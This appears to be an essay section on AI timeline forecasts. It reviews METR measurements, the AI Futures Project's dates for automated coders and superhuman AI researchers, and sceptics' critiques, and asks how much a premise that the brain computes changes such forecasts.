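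METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks systems can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

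### From measurements to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has used measurements like these to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first milestone its model predicts is an automated coder, an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) discusses several forecasting methods, including extrapolating computing power to a level based on the human brain, as Cotra's anchors do. The group's own model also depends on how much computing an automated coder requires, after allowing for better algorithms, but it estimates this from the performance of AI systems.

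At first the group used only METR's horizons, and had difficulty deciding which horizon an automated coder would have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because a new model had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he estimated then, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Along with faster measured progress, it moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

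In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more inputs. One was the leading AI developer's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. But nobody knows how much revenue an automated coder would bring in, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company can offer its customers.

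The group preferred the other input, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

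log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028. The weakest part of the calculation is its data. The doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity, and people may overestimate how much a new tool helps them. The average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

Three months later, forecast timelines became much shorter. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration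 to AI. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports that conclusion.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment to estimate that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. The group now forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world. The table lists some of the group's methods and the dates they produced.

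| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI systems' research taste (their skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
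| Keep only the runs of the full model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Beating top experts is a higher standard than matching an average person, so on their view human-level AI should arrive at the same time or earlier.

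These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. If METR overestimated AI's part in the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts have moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Other forecasts combine many people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, and the website Metaculus collects predictions from its users. Neither method requires a premise about the brain, though individual participants may rely on one.

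### Is there a premise about the brain anywhere?

None of the AI Futures Project's inputs is a fact about brains. METR measures tasks by how long they take human experts, and it could measure that time in the same way no matter how human thinking worked.

The group's model does include a related assumption. The model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If the curve levelled off at or below 100%, people would always be better at some important tasks and the automated coder would never arrive. The group sets the ceiling above 100% because it thinks AI will eventually be able to do all the tasks. It doesn't cite the brain as support, but the simulation reading would be a reason to believe this. If Penrose were right about thinking in general, the ceiling might be too high, and measurements from the steep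 part of the curve wouldn't reveal the error.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* appeals to the brain more explicitly, arguing that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks because the human brain is one. It responds to the view that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a discovery as important as the transformer, the network design behind large language models.

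It then estimates when the next discovery will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t. In the version Astral Codex Ten seems to use, the chance that the wait is longer than x years is t/(t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. If the discovery has to be as important as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

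This calculation depends heavily on the premise about the brain. Without it, human-level AI might need a discovery as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s. Setting t to about 70 years gives a median wait of about 70 years and a 25% chance that the discovery comes within about 23 years. Lindy's law is crude, but the comparison shows how a claim about the brain could move a forecast by decades.

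The brain is certainly a network of neurons, but the argument succeeds only if artificial neural networks are also similar enough to the brain to do what it does. Beniaguev's study of a single neuron suggests that one artificial unit is a poor copy of a real one. The best evidence that artificial networks are similar enough is their performance, which forecasters can cite directly.

### What do the sceptics dispute?

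The best-known sceptics of short timelines mostly object to current methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first human-level systems may use deep learning but won't be large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Both assume that some machine could reach human-level intelligence. Marcus wrote a 2015 New York Times article headlined "Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer".

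Other complaints are about learning. Commenters on the essay at Astral Codex Ten argued over whether language models can be made to keep learning from experience after release. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also named the lack of such continual learning as a weakness in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. One commenter pointed out that a new colleague who needed 100 times as much practice as a person would have to see a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five to ten.

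One objection to the measurements, raised in the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that the usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on the user. A programmer who checks every result can throw away the failures, but a company that sends results straight to its customers may need a success rate of at least 95%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours. METR's tasks suggest a working week, more than ten times as long.

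If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of the benchmark horizon, and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag by only about a year. Naam expects a longer delay because he finds that the gap is growing. He writes that the 80%-reliability horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's figures look better at lower reliability. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. So the length of task they could do at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months.

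None of these disputes depends on whether the brain computes, so convincing these sceptics that it does would hardly change their forecasts. They are like the person in the worked example who already gives S a probability of 0.9. Only critics who deny that digital machines could do what brains do, such as Penrose, might change their forecasts.

### What can AI systems tell us about the brain?

The abilities of AI systems are poor evidence that the brain computes. Engineers can often produce a result without using nature's method, as they did with aeroplanes, so a digital machine's success at a task is almost as likely if the brain doesn't compute as if it does. If a language model writes good software, then computation is enough for that task, but programmers' brains may still do it some other way.

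They are much better evidence for the part of the simulation reading that matters to a forecast. If a digital computer does a task, the task doesn't require anything more than a digital computer. Penrose's favourite example of a non-computational ability is mathematical insight. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz. He is a commentator, and his brief account doesn't explain how Claude and Alpoge divided the work. If Claude supplied the main ideas, anyone who still thinks insight is uncomputable would have to explain why the proof didn't need it.

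A result like this would make Lucas's conclusion matter even less to a forecaster, because machines would be able to prove some sentences that human mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. It would not refute his argument, which is only that every consistent machine has some sentence it can't prove.

Failures are harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Jaeger and colleagues would expect failures like these, since they think only organisms can work out for themselves what matters. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train AI systems by rewarding correct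 answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check them, and hard when success is slow to appear or difficult to define. Both explanations predict the failures, so they hardly count as evidence for one over the other.

As AI systems perform better, claims about the brain also become less important to a forecast. In the worked example, S could move a forecast by up to 40 percentage points because human-level AI by 2040 had a probability of 0.6 if S was true and 0.2 if it was false. Suppose that after several more years of progress a forecaster raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, because machines seem likely to reach the human level whether or not anyone could copy a brain. Someone who gives S a probability of 0.3 would then move only from 0.83 to 0.90 on becoming certain of it, even though S would be just as substantive as before.

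### The brain as proof of what is possible

There is still one thing that brains show and AI systems have not, which is that general learning from little data is physically possible.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that a future kind of AI will be based on it. He cites the human brain as an existence proof. He thinks most researchers who work on language models, including many who expect human-level AI, underestimate what such a system could do.

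The brain's existence doesn't establish as much as Byrnes needs. As with Harris's point about atoms, the step from brains to digital computers requires the simulation reading. Even if a digital computer could learn as the brain does, the method might not be simple enough for people to find soon. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complains that the argument quickly becomes a dispute about which prior probabilities to start from. The commenter sees other reasons to take a new paradigm seriously, such as rapid growth in computing and research spending, but thinks these alone should not raise the probability of success within ten years above about 25%.

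Still, the brain shows that a physical system can learn both quickly and generally, which removes one reason for pessimism about language models. How much this matters to a forecast depends on how likely present methods are to fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 20% chance that they will stall below the human level. If they do, the forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 40% if a digital computer could learn as the brain does and 10% if it couldn't. Becoming certain that a computer could learn this way would add at most a fifth of that 30-point difference, or six percentage points, to the overall forecast. For someone who sees an 80% chance of stalling, with the same other estimates, it could add up to 24 points.
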